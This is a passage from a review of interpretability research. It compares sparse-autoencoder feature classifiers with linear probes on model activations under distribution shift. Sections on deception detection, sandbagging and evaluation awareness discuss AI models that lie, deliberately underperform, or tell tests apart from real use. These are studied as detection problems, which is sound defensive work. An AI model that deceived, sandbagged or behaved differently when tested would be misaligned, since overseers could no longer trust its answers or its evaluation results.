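Most of the language tests used SAE designs from 2024 or earlier. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the eight covariate-shift tasks with Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design that nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Probes on raw activity still did better than probes on SAE features in both Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

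Replacing 30 per cent of the tokens with "..." while training the SAE narrowed the gap. This separates words that usually occur together, and it also reduced absorption in most tests. The SAE probes' average score on the shifted tasks rose by 1.48 per cent for Pythia and 2.4 per cent for Gemma.

Linear probes also outperform SAEs on artificial data in which each concept is known to have its own direction. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), linear probes trained to detect the 4,096 most common features had an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. This test had no distribution shift, so part of the SAEs' disadvantage comes from how well they learn the features.

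In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied a shift in which familiar concepts appear in new combinations. For example, an SAE's training data might include concepts 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, while 1 and 3 appear together only in the test data. An SAE's encoder is a fixed function fitted to the training combinations, so it could plausibly fail on new ones. The alternative is to solve for the best sparse combination of directions separately for each input.

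In artificial data, solving for each input's feature activations worked almost perfectly with the true directions but did not fix the problem with the directions an SAE had learned, so the main weakness was the dictionary rather than the encoder. On real model activity, the researchers learned a different dictionary and again solved for each input. This method outperformed TopK SAEs on all eight Gemma-2-2B datasets, and in Pythia-70M it also outperformed probes on raw activity.

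Their theory also predicts that linear probes will struggle. If 100 out of a million concepts are present at once, recovering all of them takes roughly 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one, far more than most models have. But a probe needs to find only one concept, and harmful intent was evidently easy to detect with a linear method in Gemma.

### When probes on raw activity fail as well

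Deception is a harder test for both methods. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on one collection of lies and tested them on four other kinds. For comparison, they trained a separate probe on half of each test set, reading the model's activity on a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive. These are the AUROCs for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at a layer two thirds of the way through the model:

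| Kind of lie | Linear probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Giving wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe scored honest answers above lies 87 per cent of the time. The pattern it had learned was reversed for this kind of lie. SAE features did not fix this problem. In Gemma-2-27B, Moustafa and colleagues found that the features performed about as well as raw activity overall.

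A related experiment suggests that choosing directions by their meaning can help, even without an SAE. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) split the activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into principal components, the directions along which it varies most. They used a language model to judge whether the contrast between the examples at the two extremes of each component looked like a general sign of deception. They then trained a probe on only the highest-scoring components.

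This closed 78 per cent of the gap between an ordinary probe and one trained directly on the test data for reports about insider trading, and 25 per cent for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The directions that the ordinary probe weighted most seemed to encode surface details of the training data. These results support the original argument that a few meaningful directions should transfer better, but the directions didn't have to come from a sparse dictionary.

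### Why the studies disagree

How a classifier combines tokens can decide which method wins. Kantamneni and colleagues normally read only the last token, and on that basis SAE probes beat the alternatives on 2.2 per cent of datasets. In a further test on 60 datasets, they gave the SAE probe each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, and its win rate rose to 19.6 per cent. The comparison was unfair, because the linear probe still saw only the last token. They then added a linear probe that also reads the whole prompt:

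score = Σ α_t (v·h_t)

Here h_t is the activation at token t, v is a trained direction, and α_t is a trained weight that is larger for more relevant tokens. The SAE probes' win rate against this baseline fell to 8.7 per cent.

Gallifant and colleagues gave the feature-based classifier every token and the linear probe only the last, which probably explains part of the favourable toxicity result. An insult early in a text may leave little trace at the last token. For harmful intent, however, Smith and colleagues gained little from reading more tokens, apparently because Gemma collects that information at the marker that ends the user's turn.

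Adding features to a classifier usually improves its fit to the training data, but can also introduce accidental cues. Kantamneni and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 rank eight features by how relevant their labels were to each of three tasks. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about matching questions with answers. They concluded that the third task, recognising politicians, needed all eight. The gain for "living room" was small compared with the fall from 0.99 to 0.64, so accidental cues were not the main problem there.

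The SAE's own training data can also limit a classifier. Smith and colleagues first used SAEs trained on general text. Training them further on conversations closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Including the task's own prompts in that training made no clear difference.

The kind of shift may matter as much as any of these choices. A feature tied to one phrase stops working when the language changes, but a toxicity classifier with many features can use whichever ones still fire. A new dataset can change which accidental cues are present and rotate the subspace where the model's activity is concentrated. Averaging over several shifts can hide both a large gain and a large loss, as the DINOv2 results show.

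### What a failure can mean

When a feature-based classifier fails on new inputs, the concept may be missing from the dictionary or spread over several features by splitting and absorption. The dictionary may also contain a good feature that the search did not find, as Heindrich and colleagues argue for answerability. In each case, a better SAE or search might fix the problem.

A failure could also mean that the model doesn't represent the category as one concept. Smith and colleagues point out that "harmful intent" depends partly on the values of the people who label the data, so even a perfect dictionary might not capture it in a few features. Still, the linear probe transfers almost perfectly, which shows that the model's activations contain a consistent signal. That signal could be a mixture of many concepts that the model doesn't represent as a separate concept.

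*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes a linear probe in Gemma-3-1B that could predict whether a prompt was a test or ordinary use. No single SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the probe's direction. A feature with a similarity of 0.20 accounts for only 4 per cent of the direction's squared length, so reproducing the direction from features at right angles to one another would take at least 25 of them. Most of the features whose activation differed most between the two kinds of prompt responded to formatting. The probe may therefore have relied partly on formatting too, and the model may not use the probe's direction.

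### What a successful classifier leaves open

A classifier can succeed by relying on a quirk in how its dataset was built. One feature that fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the ChatGPT samples were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The feature would keep working on any new dataset with the same quirk.

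A classifier can also score well without accurately learned feature directions. Korznikov and colleagues kept the directions of some SAEs close to random, and k-sparse probes on these SAEs scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 on normal ones.

Even a classifier that transfers well may use features that don't help produce the behaviour. Gallifant and colleagues used features from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to predict whether the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter version would answer a question correctly. The predictions were nearly as good as those from the larger model's own features, and sometimes better. The smaller model's features can't have caused the larger model's answers, so they must have reflected something about the questions, such as their difficulty. The larger model's features may also have reflected the questions without affecting its answers.
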